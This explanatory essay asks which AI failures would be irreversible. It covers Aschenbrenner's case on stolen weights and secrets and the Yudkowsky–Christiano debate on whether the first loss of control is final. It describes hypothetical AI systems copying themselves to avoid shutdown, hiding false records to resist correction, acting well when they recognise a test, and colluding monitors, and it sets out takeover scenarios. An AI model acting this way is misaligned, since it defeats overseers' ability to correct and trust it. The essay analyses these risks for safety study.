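# Which AI failures would be irreversible, and whether the years before superintelligence matter most

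## What makes an AI failure irreversible

An AI failure is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be so expensive or slow that nobody able to try would succeed in time. Most AI failures that people encounter today can be undone. If a chatbot makes up a fact or writes faulty code, someone can correct the text or patch the program, and if the fault is in the model itself, the developer can retrain or withdraw it. The concern is about rarer and larger failures, such as loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control. Regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

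A society can learn from its mistakes if it can repair them. But if some AI failures can't be repaired, the years when people can still prevent them matter more than the years afterwards, and that earlier period may be the years just before AI surpasses people at most things.

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. *Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that make AI training work or make it cheaper, and an employee can take one out of the company just by remembering it. *Superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) defines it more loosely as AI that can do approximately everything better than you can.

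An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI is doing AI research. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a mixture of AI agents, human researchers and automated tests could produce the same feedback without a single program that rewrites itself, though shortages of chips, energy or room for experiments might slow it.

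### Three senses of the word

In a literal sense, every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working and can never get those hours back. The word therefore needs a definition to be useful in an argument, but researchers often don't give one. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that used the idea substantially and found that about three quarters never defined it. In some articles, the word meant that no reversal was possible at all, as with an extinct species. In others, it meant that no reversal was possible on a timescale that matters to people, which leaves open whether that is a few decades or ten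 thousand years.

For AI it helps to separate three senses. The strictest is physical impossibility, and human extinction is the clearest case.

In a looser sense, a failure is irreversible if it could be undone, but only with too much hardship or expense. Suppose a country runs its hospitals, banks and power grid on an AI system that it no longer trusts. It could switch the system off tomorrow, but would then go without those services for months. Sunstein uses roughly this sense when he writes of climate damage that is "at best difficult and expensive to reverse". This sense involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much hardship or expense is too much, and for whom. In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term and asked whether each was purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

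In the remaining sense, a failure is irreversible because the people who want to reverse it lack the power to do so. A ruler who took over a state with the help of AI could easily resign at any time but does not want to, and the people who want the ruler gone have lost the means to force it. Irreversibility of this kind is much harder to establish than the irreversibility of extinction, because it depends on a forecast of how people will behave, and rulers die and their allies change sides. A good part of the disagreement about AI is over such forecasts.

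### Four causes

*Reversible experiments*, a study of the deep burial of nuclear waste, counts a technology as reversible only if people can stop its further spread and undo its bad effects. Deep burial is not reversible on that analysis. An AI failure could also fall short of these conditions, for at least four reasons.

An AI failure may be irreversible because copies of the model have spread too widely to recall. If a thief posts a model's weights online and thousands of people download them, the developer can't remove those copies by deleting its own.

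The system itself may resist correction. An AI agent might copy itself to another server because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. It could do this without being hostile or conscious. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may come to protect itself from shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as conditional, since it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

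An AI failure may be irreversible because the people who would correct it are dead or powerless. A general who uses AI-run weapons to seize a state could dismiss every judge and officer able to remove him.

Finally, repair may take longer than the time available. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems might gain important new abilities every month while a government needed a year to agree on a rule for the first of them. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between consequential changes in AI with the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. If changes come faster than people can respond, that is only a warning sign, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the system back until they do.

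These causes explain why pulling the plug, the common answer to AI failures, would not always be enough. It works well for a model running on known machines, but people must notice the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and stop it without causing something worse. Copies of the model prevent that tracing. Dependence on the system prevents a safe shutdown, because an organisation can keep the legal right to switch something off long after it has lost any workable way of doing without it. Switching off the source also doesn't undo effects that have already spread to other systems, or decisions that people have already made based on its output.

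### Existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to cut down its potential "permanently and drastically". The damage must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as "endurable". Either would be horrible, and the end of everything for many of its victims, but humanity could eventually recover.

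The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* uses Ord's own remarks to explain that this definition does not imply that only humans count. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can rebuild, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Sienicki and Sienicki keep extinction and irreversible collapse but replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay numerous and prosperous but lose all real influence over civilisation's direction. The difference matters for AI because some people might not consider a comfortable population with no say in its future a dystopia. Whether it counts as a catastrophe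 depends on how much one values having a say.

If a disaster must be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, people living through it may be unable to tell whether one has happened, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Shortly after a totalitarian regime used AI to take over the world, its rule might look permanent, but an observer could not be certain. If the regime fell after thirty years, no existential catastrophe would have taken place. One solution is to define the catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, the takeover can count as a catastrophe at once, even if the regime later falls.

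Under any of these definitions, waiting cannot prove that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by a chosen date shows only that recovery hasn't happened yet. Anyone who calls an AI failure irreversible therefore has to explain what would block every realistic way of recovering. The four causes above are possible explanations.

### Catastrophe and recovery

A disaster leads to permanent loss only if recovery fails. The chance of such a loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the chance that recovery fails once the disaster has happened.

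Ranking AI failures by likelihood alone can put them in the wrong order, because some are harder to recover from than others. In one invented case, a cyberattack by AI agents that brings down most of the world's infrastructure has a 20% chance of happening, and society would have a 75% chance of recovering. The chance of permanent loss is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. In another, an AI system has only an 8% chance of escaping all human control, but the chance of recovery is 10%. The chance of permanent loss is 0.08 × 0.90, or 7.2%. The escape is therefore the greater danger to the long-term future, even though it is less than half as likely as the attack.

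Multiplying the probabilities also shows where effort helps. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides the road to extinction into three stages: something causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe becomes global, and the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. The paper gives the chance of extinction as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, with one factor for each stage, the later two conditional on the stage before. Halving any factor halves the total, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easiest to halve. In the cyberattack case, cutting the chance of the attack to 10% does as much good as raising the chance of recovery to 87.5%, since either lowers the chance of permanent loss to 2.5%. If recovery is almost certain to fail and nothing can change that, money spent on it is wasted and only prevention can reduce the risk. People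 who believe AI failures can be irreversible think that some would leave almost no chance of recovery, whatever anyone did.

In the cyberattack example, 20 of 100 possible futures contain the attack and 15 of those recover, so the chance of permanent loss is 5%. Some permanent losses involve no catastrophe, such as a slow surrender of decisions to machines, and Sienicki and Sienicki add these as a separate term. If their probability were 2%, a world that faced only the cyberattack would have a total risk of 7%, and even excellent disaster planning would not reduce the 2%. The recovery rate is also a misleading measure of safety, because it can fall as the world becomes safer. Suppose better security prevents ten of the recoverable attacks and one of the others. Five of the remaining nine attacks are recoverable, so the recovery rate falls from 75% to 56%, even though there are fewer attacks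 and fewer permanent losses.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that plans should be based on the *point of no return*, the moment after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. This may come before the visible event people usually picture as an AI takeover, with machines issuing orders and controlling the armed forces. The *window* is the period before the point of no return, when action can still change the outcome. Research that takes ten years to produce results will come too late if the window closes in five, even if nothing visible happens for fifteen.

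Kokotajlo offers three illustrations:

- A company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. The conquest may take years, but the outcome is settled.
- Many weaker AI systems run parts of the economy. Their abilities grow faster than the methods for controlling them, and they earn so much money that no political movement can slow them down.
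- AI is not yet very capable except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government or company will take the risk seriously.

In the last two cases, the point of no return comes before anyone has built a superintelligence. The arrival of a capability, the point of no return and the physical harm have different dates, and a forecast of one does not give the others. Mowshowitz draws the same distinctions and adds further dates, including the time when AI has taken over AI research and humans are "functionally out of the loop". Climate change is similar, because its effects lag so far behind their causes that the time to act may have passed long before the damage peaks. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's advice to attend to the time of action rather than the time of the event.

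The point of no return is less precise than the phrase suggests. Kokotajlo originally defined it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, even if humanity as a whole still could. In the persuasion case, governments could still shut down every data centre but lack the will, which a frightening accident might restore. The other two cases also depend on a judgement that persuasion or politics will fail, and people living through them could not be certain of that, just as Greaves's observer could not be certain about the regime. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz both accept that influence may also be lost over years, with no single decisive day, and Kokotajlo allows that the loss may already have begun. Any date for the point of no return would then be approximate.

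### Five positions

Writers on AI disagree about which causes of irreversibility will actually arise, and when. Some argue that nobody can recall stolen weights or leaked algorithmic secrets, so protection has to come before the theft. Others hold that the first serious loss of control may be final, because an AI capable of taking over would leave nobody able to try again. A third argument is that AI could lock in one group's power, or one set of values, for a very long time. A fourth is that people could hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, even without a theft, escape or coup. Sceptics answer that most AI harms will remain limited and visible enough for people to correct, as they have corrected the faults of earlier technologies.

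## The argument that leaked AI secrets cannot be recalled

After a theft, a company can change its passwords and prosecute the thief, but it can't make a rival forget what it learned. Leopold Aschenbrenner based an argument on this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and was starting an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do roughly any job people do remotely. He argues that the United States is ahead in building AGI, that poor security at AI companies will give away this lead, and that the loss will be irreversible.

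### Why secrets come before weights

An AI company has to protect both the weights of its models and its algorithmic secrets, and Aschenbrenner thinks protecting the secrets is more urgent. In 2024, stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to build it would not have helped China much. The weights most worth stealing would be those of AGI, which nobody had built yet, but he believed the companies were already inventing the methods AGI would need.

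His reason was the *data wall*. Companies had improved their models largely by training bigger ones on more text from the internet, and they were running out of text. To get further they needed a new approach, and the candidates included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves. Aschenbrenner compared the missing breakthrough to the second stage of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go first by imitating people and then by playing against itself. A rival would need the new methods to get past the data wall, however many chips it bought, and once it had them it could improve every model it trained afterwards.

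He concluded that secrets need the strictest protection years before weights do. Work on protecting the weights can't wait either, because secure data centres take years to design and build. If AGI arrived before they were ready, the United States would have to choose between pressing ahead with a model that China could steal and pausing until they were.

Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He called this failure irreversible. Nobody can take back leaked knowledge, almost certainly, but whether the United States could rebuild its advantage depends on how valuable the stolen methods are and how long they stay valuable.

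The argument also requires that companies can keep secrets, since there is no point in trying to prevent a leak that will happen anyway. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, where an employee could give away most of the firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet the edge often lasts for years. He thought AI companies could reach that standard by themselves but would need the government's help to withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence.

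### How much a stolen method is worth

Better methods let a company reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress and includes better data as well as better algorithms. Aschenbrenner put the trend at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2.

The gains multiply from year to year, so a rival whose methods are *t* years out of date needs 10^(0.5*t*) times as much computing power to match the leader. That is 10 times as much after two years, about 32 times after three and 100 times after four. A company with 100,000 chips and current methods could therefore match a rival with a million chips and methods two years old. Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power depends on a lead of two to four years. He estimated that American export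 controls on chips made computing perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese companies, so leaking one year's worth of new methods would cancel the controls' effect.

Some later estimates of the yearly rate are close to Aschenbrenner's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, which range from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year among models from 2023 to 2025. That estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training. At that rate, a follower with one-hundredth of the computing power needed to reach a given level today could reach it in 13 to 20 months. Faster progress makes a year's worth of secrets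 more valuable to steal, but it also makes them go out of date sooner.

Suppose a Chinese company is two years behind and copies everything the leader knows in a single day. Its disadvantage in methods falls from a factor of 10 to nothing. If it steals nothing more, and its own research adds only a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, it will be behind by a factor of 1.8 after one year and by a factor of 10 again after four. The leader would then have regained its lead, even though the leak couldn't be undone. But Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027, and four years is too long to wait on that timetable. Also, if later methods built on a stolen method for getting past the data wall, that method wouldn't lose its value the way a minor efficiency trick does.

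### What a lead buys

A *lead* is how many months the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would leave room for safety.

American developers partway through an intelligence explosion might stop trusting their newest systems and want to pause for six months to work on alignment. If they had a two-year lead, they would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but with a two-month lead they would be four months behind unless their rival paused too. Aschenbrenner calls such a pause "cashing in" part of the lead. The same months could go towards defences against new weapons or give officials time to think.

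Aschenbrenner expects AI to do years of research in months, which would make a lead of even a few months matter more than it normally does. A one-year lead might separate a system about as capable as a person from one that is vastly superhuman. He compares the military effect with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two armies were of similar size, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more.

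The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion. If AI develops gradually, a follower gets each new ability a little later and the leader gains no decisive advantage. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and a company two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of an American competitor. Aschenbrenner accepts this point, and in *IV. The Project* he expects the government to take charge and the leading companies to merge.

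Anthropic's more recent *2028 AI leadership* argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that the chance to secure it may not last. Anthropic, itself one of the companies in the race, attributes China's progress partly to evasion of export controls and partly to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Guarding secrets inside the laboratory would not stop either practice. The proposal also assumes that the United States can still widen its lead after years of leakage, which would make the damage less final than Aschenbrenner feared.

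### The theft of an AI researcher

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before an intelligence explosion. A thief who stole the weights, rather than only the methods, could skip training and immediately run many copies of the model as a large research staff. China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. It would not be left with outdated methods, because the stolen model could invent new ones.

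Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe such a theft in detail in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were later.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-1 is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. China's leaders consider stealing it but think they may get only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they wait for a better model. Its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace of progress, and in February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal its weights. A monitoring system detects the transfer and the White House soon finds out, but nobody can get the weights back. The president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese AI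 company DeepCent, but they do little damage because the company has gathered its chips at a guarded site with no outside connections.

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its chips are worse. It needs about a month to get the stolen model running well, with help from the model itself. Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3. The theft keeps China competitive but doesn't give it the lead.

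OpenBrain then closes most of the fast connections to its data centres, so that copying the next model's huge file would take more than three months. Its algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, and one spy keeps passing them to Beijing until August. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about secrets, which he thought could be defended, but he expected protecting weights to take years. The story is only an illustration, though, and the theft is one of its assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes a similar theft by a rival more than six months behind, but it comes from the same group, so it adds little independent support.

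### Whether rivals would find the methods anyway

In the 2024 interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. He asked Aschenbrenner why Chinese researchers couldn't find the next breakthrough themselves if it is simple enough to write on a napkin, and what a spy would copy if it depends on the intuition of a few gifted people.

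Aschenbrenner replied that the recipe for a model is easy to pass on, unlike the practical skill of running a huge training run. He thought Chinese companies already had enough of that skill and lacked only the recipe. Patel asked why they could master the engineering but not discover the recipe. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and answered with a story about the atomic bomb.

In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission in case it helped Germany. Many thought secrecy had no place in science. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, a material needed to sustain the chain reaction. Szilard asked him to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not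 work. With no published result to correct the mistake, the German project turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed it.

Secrecy helped in that case because a rival, Bothe, had made a mistake that publication would have exposed. If Bothe had measured correctly, Fermi's silence would have gained little. Counting on every Chinese AI company to make a comparable mistake is risky. Patel gave the example of Soviet scientists who thought they had a better design than the American bomb, but were ordered to copy the American one by the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Patel took this as a sign that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the stolen design.

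Aschenbrenner's best answer is that secrecy can be temporary. He told Patel that two years would make "all the difference" and that even six months would matter. On this view, it would be acceptable for China to rediscover everything once the United States had come safely through the intelligence explosion. He also expected the gap to widen on its own, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and freely available models would fall behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks his prediction about freely available models as his clearest miss.

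A thief also needs chips and electricity. Aschenbrenner thought that China could get both. He estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much for the same performance, which he thought a determined government could afford, and noted that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. But the more China can do without stolen secrets, the less the United States gains by protecting them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also favours a national effort, describes Chinese laboratories as genuine contenders even without espionage.

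### The price of secrecy

Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms designed for classified material and accept constant monitoring. He admits that this would slow them down. If each company worked at 90% of its normal speed and kept its results secret, he argues, the country would still be better off than if rivals copied everything. No company has much reason to slow down alone, since it would fall behind its competitors.

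This answers the complaint that security slows progress in general, but it does not address the effect on safety research, which needs people free to look for faults and report them. In *AI 2027*, apart from the spies, only 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, and just 10 of them work on alignment. OpenBrain later sidelines or dismisses staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk. Secrecy could give safety work extra months while removing many of the people who would do it.

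Secrecy could also put a very powerful technology in few hands. Patel objected that a government with superintelligence could stage a coup as easily as a company could. Aschenbrenner answered that American courts, Congress and the constitution had restrained a government with overwhelming force for two centuries, whereas nobody had tested such restraints on a company's chief executive. *America's Superintelligence Project* expresses less confidence in the existing checks and proposes controls modelled on the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Patel added that a government takeover of the industry would itself be irreversible, so it would be better to wait for more evidence. Aschenbrenner did not want an immediate takeover, but feared that the government would act too late to protect the secrets.

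### Races and sabotage

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner presents his account of an AI race as a description, but that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If American officials treat AI as a weapon that China must not get, Chinese officials have reason to treat it the same way. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his account was mainly descriptive, and that both governments would see the importance of superintelligence without his help. But he also said he would probably have kept quiet if the companies had been secure, because he didn't want to alert China further, so he evidently thought his words could have some effect.

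He thinks a treaty is unrealistic while the race is close. He argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building more. With AI, a country that broke an agreement and got a few months ahead might win outright. He therefore thinks the United States should first secure a clear lead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

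China might attack before it received the offer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this argument against critics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will threaten its rivals if it controls the system and everyone if it loses control, so rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney) lists the means they might use, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the centres' power supply.

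Aschenbrenner foresaw this danger. He told Patel that a country about to fall permanently behind would have an enormous incentive to strike first, and that the United States might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called a terrible option. He still considers a close race more dangerous, because a rival that is sure to lose has reason to accept a deal. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a rival has reason to attack, and that the threat of attack could persuade countries not to seek such a lead. The two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted for safety could lead to war if China doubted the American promise or thought a single strike could still succeed.

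## The argument that the first loss of control may be final

A two-year lead would give a developer time to work on safety, but MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that time alone would be enough. People usually master a difficult technology by failing, finding out why and trying again. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky argued that this method stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. He and Nate Soares made the same case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares making such an AI safe to launching a space probe that engineers can't reach once it leaves the ground.

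### The first critical try

A *critical try* is an attempt to run an AI that could take over if its alignment failed. The attempt is critical because the AI is that powerful, even if it goes well. Developers may have run thousands of experiments before the first critical try, and many of those may have gone badly.

Yudkowsky thinks that people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He would also accept an AI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks people have neither unlimited retries nor that much time. He expects that two years after one developer has an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will have one too.

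If so, it would not be enough for one developer to get alignment right. Suppose each of the six developers has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all six succeed is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Developers who copied one another's methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring that chance closer to 90%. Yudkowsky concludes that the first to succeed must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

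### How a failure could become final

The argument starts with an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its answers score well, and they can't simply look inside it to see what its goals are. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warn that such training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people.

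An AI with the wrong goals has a reason to avoid correction. Imagine an AI shop manager that has learned to maximise the sales it records, including false ones. If the owner corrected it to count only real sales, its recorded sales would fall, so an AI that plans ahead would have a reason to prevent the correction. Yudkowsky says that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so.

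While the AI is weak, its resistance fails too, because the owner notices the false entries and the developer retrains the model. A far more capable AI might hide the entries from every auditor, or make sure that nobody could retrain it. Resistance starts to work at some point between the two. That point depends on the AI's abilities, but also on what equipment it controls, whom it can persuade and how well people defend themselves, so nobody can locate it from a test score.

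One critical try might be enough if tests on AIs below the line predicted how AIs above it would behave. Engineers can get a new bridge right the first time because they know how to apply what they learned from a scale model. Yudkowsky doubts that AI will be so predictable, partly because greater ability opens up new options. For example, evolution favoured people whose desires led them to leave more descendants, but the same desires no longer had that result once people were clever enough to invent contraception.

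An AI may also behave well only because it knows it is too weak to take control. A tester can stage a chance to escape, but an AI that recognises the test can act as the tester hopes, and nobody can safely offer it a real chance. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can already recognise a test, and that they adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

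Researchers disagree about how much the good behaviour of today's AIs proves. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". Good behaviour is some evidence about a model's goals, but it is weakest in the case Yudkowsky fears, because an AI waiting for its chance would also behave well.

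### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center. His 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, begins with a long list of agreements. He thought there was a good chance that AI would deliberately and irreversibly take power away from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people might not agree on the danger until it arrived.

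He also agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from this that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can deliberately build small models that show alignment failures, and can try to work out what is happening inside a model whose behaviour they already understand. Similarly, a surgeon's first operation on a living patient is critical for the patient, but it is much safer if the surgeon has practised.

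*AGI Ruin* accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but predicts that many of the worst problems will appear only in stronger ones. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much of that information will apply to stronger systems.

Deception is the hardest case for Christiano's argument, because an AI that hides its goals could also hide other faults. He answered that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can then find the other faults, and if they don't, those faults won't matter because the deceptive AI will already have won. This works only if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, since a team that wrongly believed its model was honest would trust every later test of that model.

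Christiano thought that having only one critical try made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. A company can sell a very useful AI without solving alignment, so customers and accidents won't necessarily force it to solve the problem. An aircraft maker whose planes keep crashing has to find out why before it can sell many more, but an AI company might satisfy its customers for a decade and still be unprepared for the first system that could take over.

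He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. An AI strong enough to stop every other developer could also impose a new world order, and governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in smaller steps, by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up resources that a hostile AI would need to grow quickly.

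### Gradual progress and AI guards

Gradual progress would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that tests below the line reveal little about behaviour above it. Christiano expected developers to keep training their systems as intelligence rose slowly, without a sudden leap from harmless to all-powerful, so the last model below the line would be very similar to the first one above it. He also thought that AIs could not easily conceal their abilities, because training constantly favours those that do impressive things. That is a good reason to expect warning of new abilities, but a weaker reason to expect warning about goals, since an AI can demonstrate all its abilities without revealing its goals.

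Christiano preferred animal breeding to evolution as an analogy, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, but he expected the method to break down at some level far beyond human ability. On this view, careful training might take developers safely past the first dangerous systems, though not all the way to superintelligence.

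Even gradual progress can be too fast for researchers to understand one generation of models before the next arrives. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes another possibility, in which predictable improvement ends in a jump. It might be hard to keep a system at the level where it is just good enough to do research by itself.

Christiano answered that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he expected it to be able to greatly accelerate alignment research too. Yudkowsky objected that people could not check the AI's ideas. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is often true, but an alignment method might contain a fault that shows only above the line. Companies also have to choose to spend AI labour on safety. In October 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed the researcher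 Ajeya Cotra, leading developers said they planned to do so, but none had promised a particular share.

Having AIs check one another would weaken another step in the argument, that an AI that wants to resist correction would succeed. An AI that could outwit every human guard might still fail against guards as capable as itself. If one AI monitor catches 90% of attempts, three monitors with unrelated weaknesses would miss one in a thousand, but three copies of the same model might all miss the same one in ten. If other AIs remained trustworthy after one had failed, they could also help people contain it, so the first loss of control might not be final.

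Yudkowsky thinks such guards would eventually change sides. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because they could offer each other more than people could offer them. His objection assumes that all the guards have goals that people did not intend. It is weaker if some are aligned or if the guards are too limited to make such a deal. But in Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a large population of fast, expert AIs makes the world harder for people to understand. Even with more guards, people might then be unable to tell whether the guards were still protecting them.

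### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions humans make today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

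He gave shorter-term figures in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow. The 10% allows for some slowing and the one in three does not, so dividing the first by the second does not show that he thinks 30% of superintelligences would take over.

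Paul Christiano's estimates used to be much lower. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he used a figure of about 10% for the whole risk, which he defined rather narrowly, and thought very good preparation might cut it to 5%. By November 2026 he was giving roughly the same figure for a single year.

Christiano's reasons had to do with the speed of AI progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to findings by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as saying that his main short-term worry was the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the dates, Christiano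 could have described much the same world in 2016.

Christiano has therefore moved closer to Yudkowsky's alarm without adopting all of his reasoning. In 2022 he expected developers to learn a great deal from weaker systems, but they would have little time to do so in a case he now describes, where AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He told Patel that the methods for assessing risk are probably too immature to show when things are going wrong. He also thinks that no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. He was already counting on such help in 2022, but in the faster case it would have to arrive within months.

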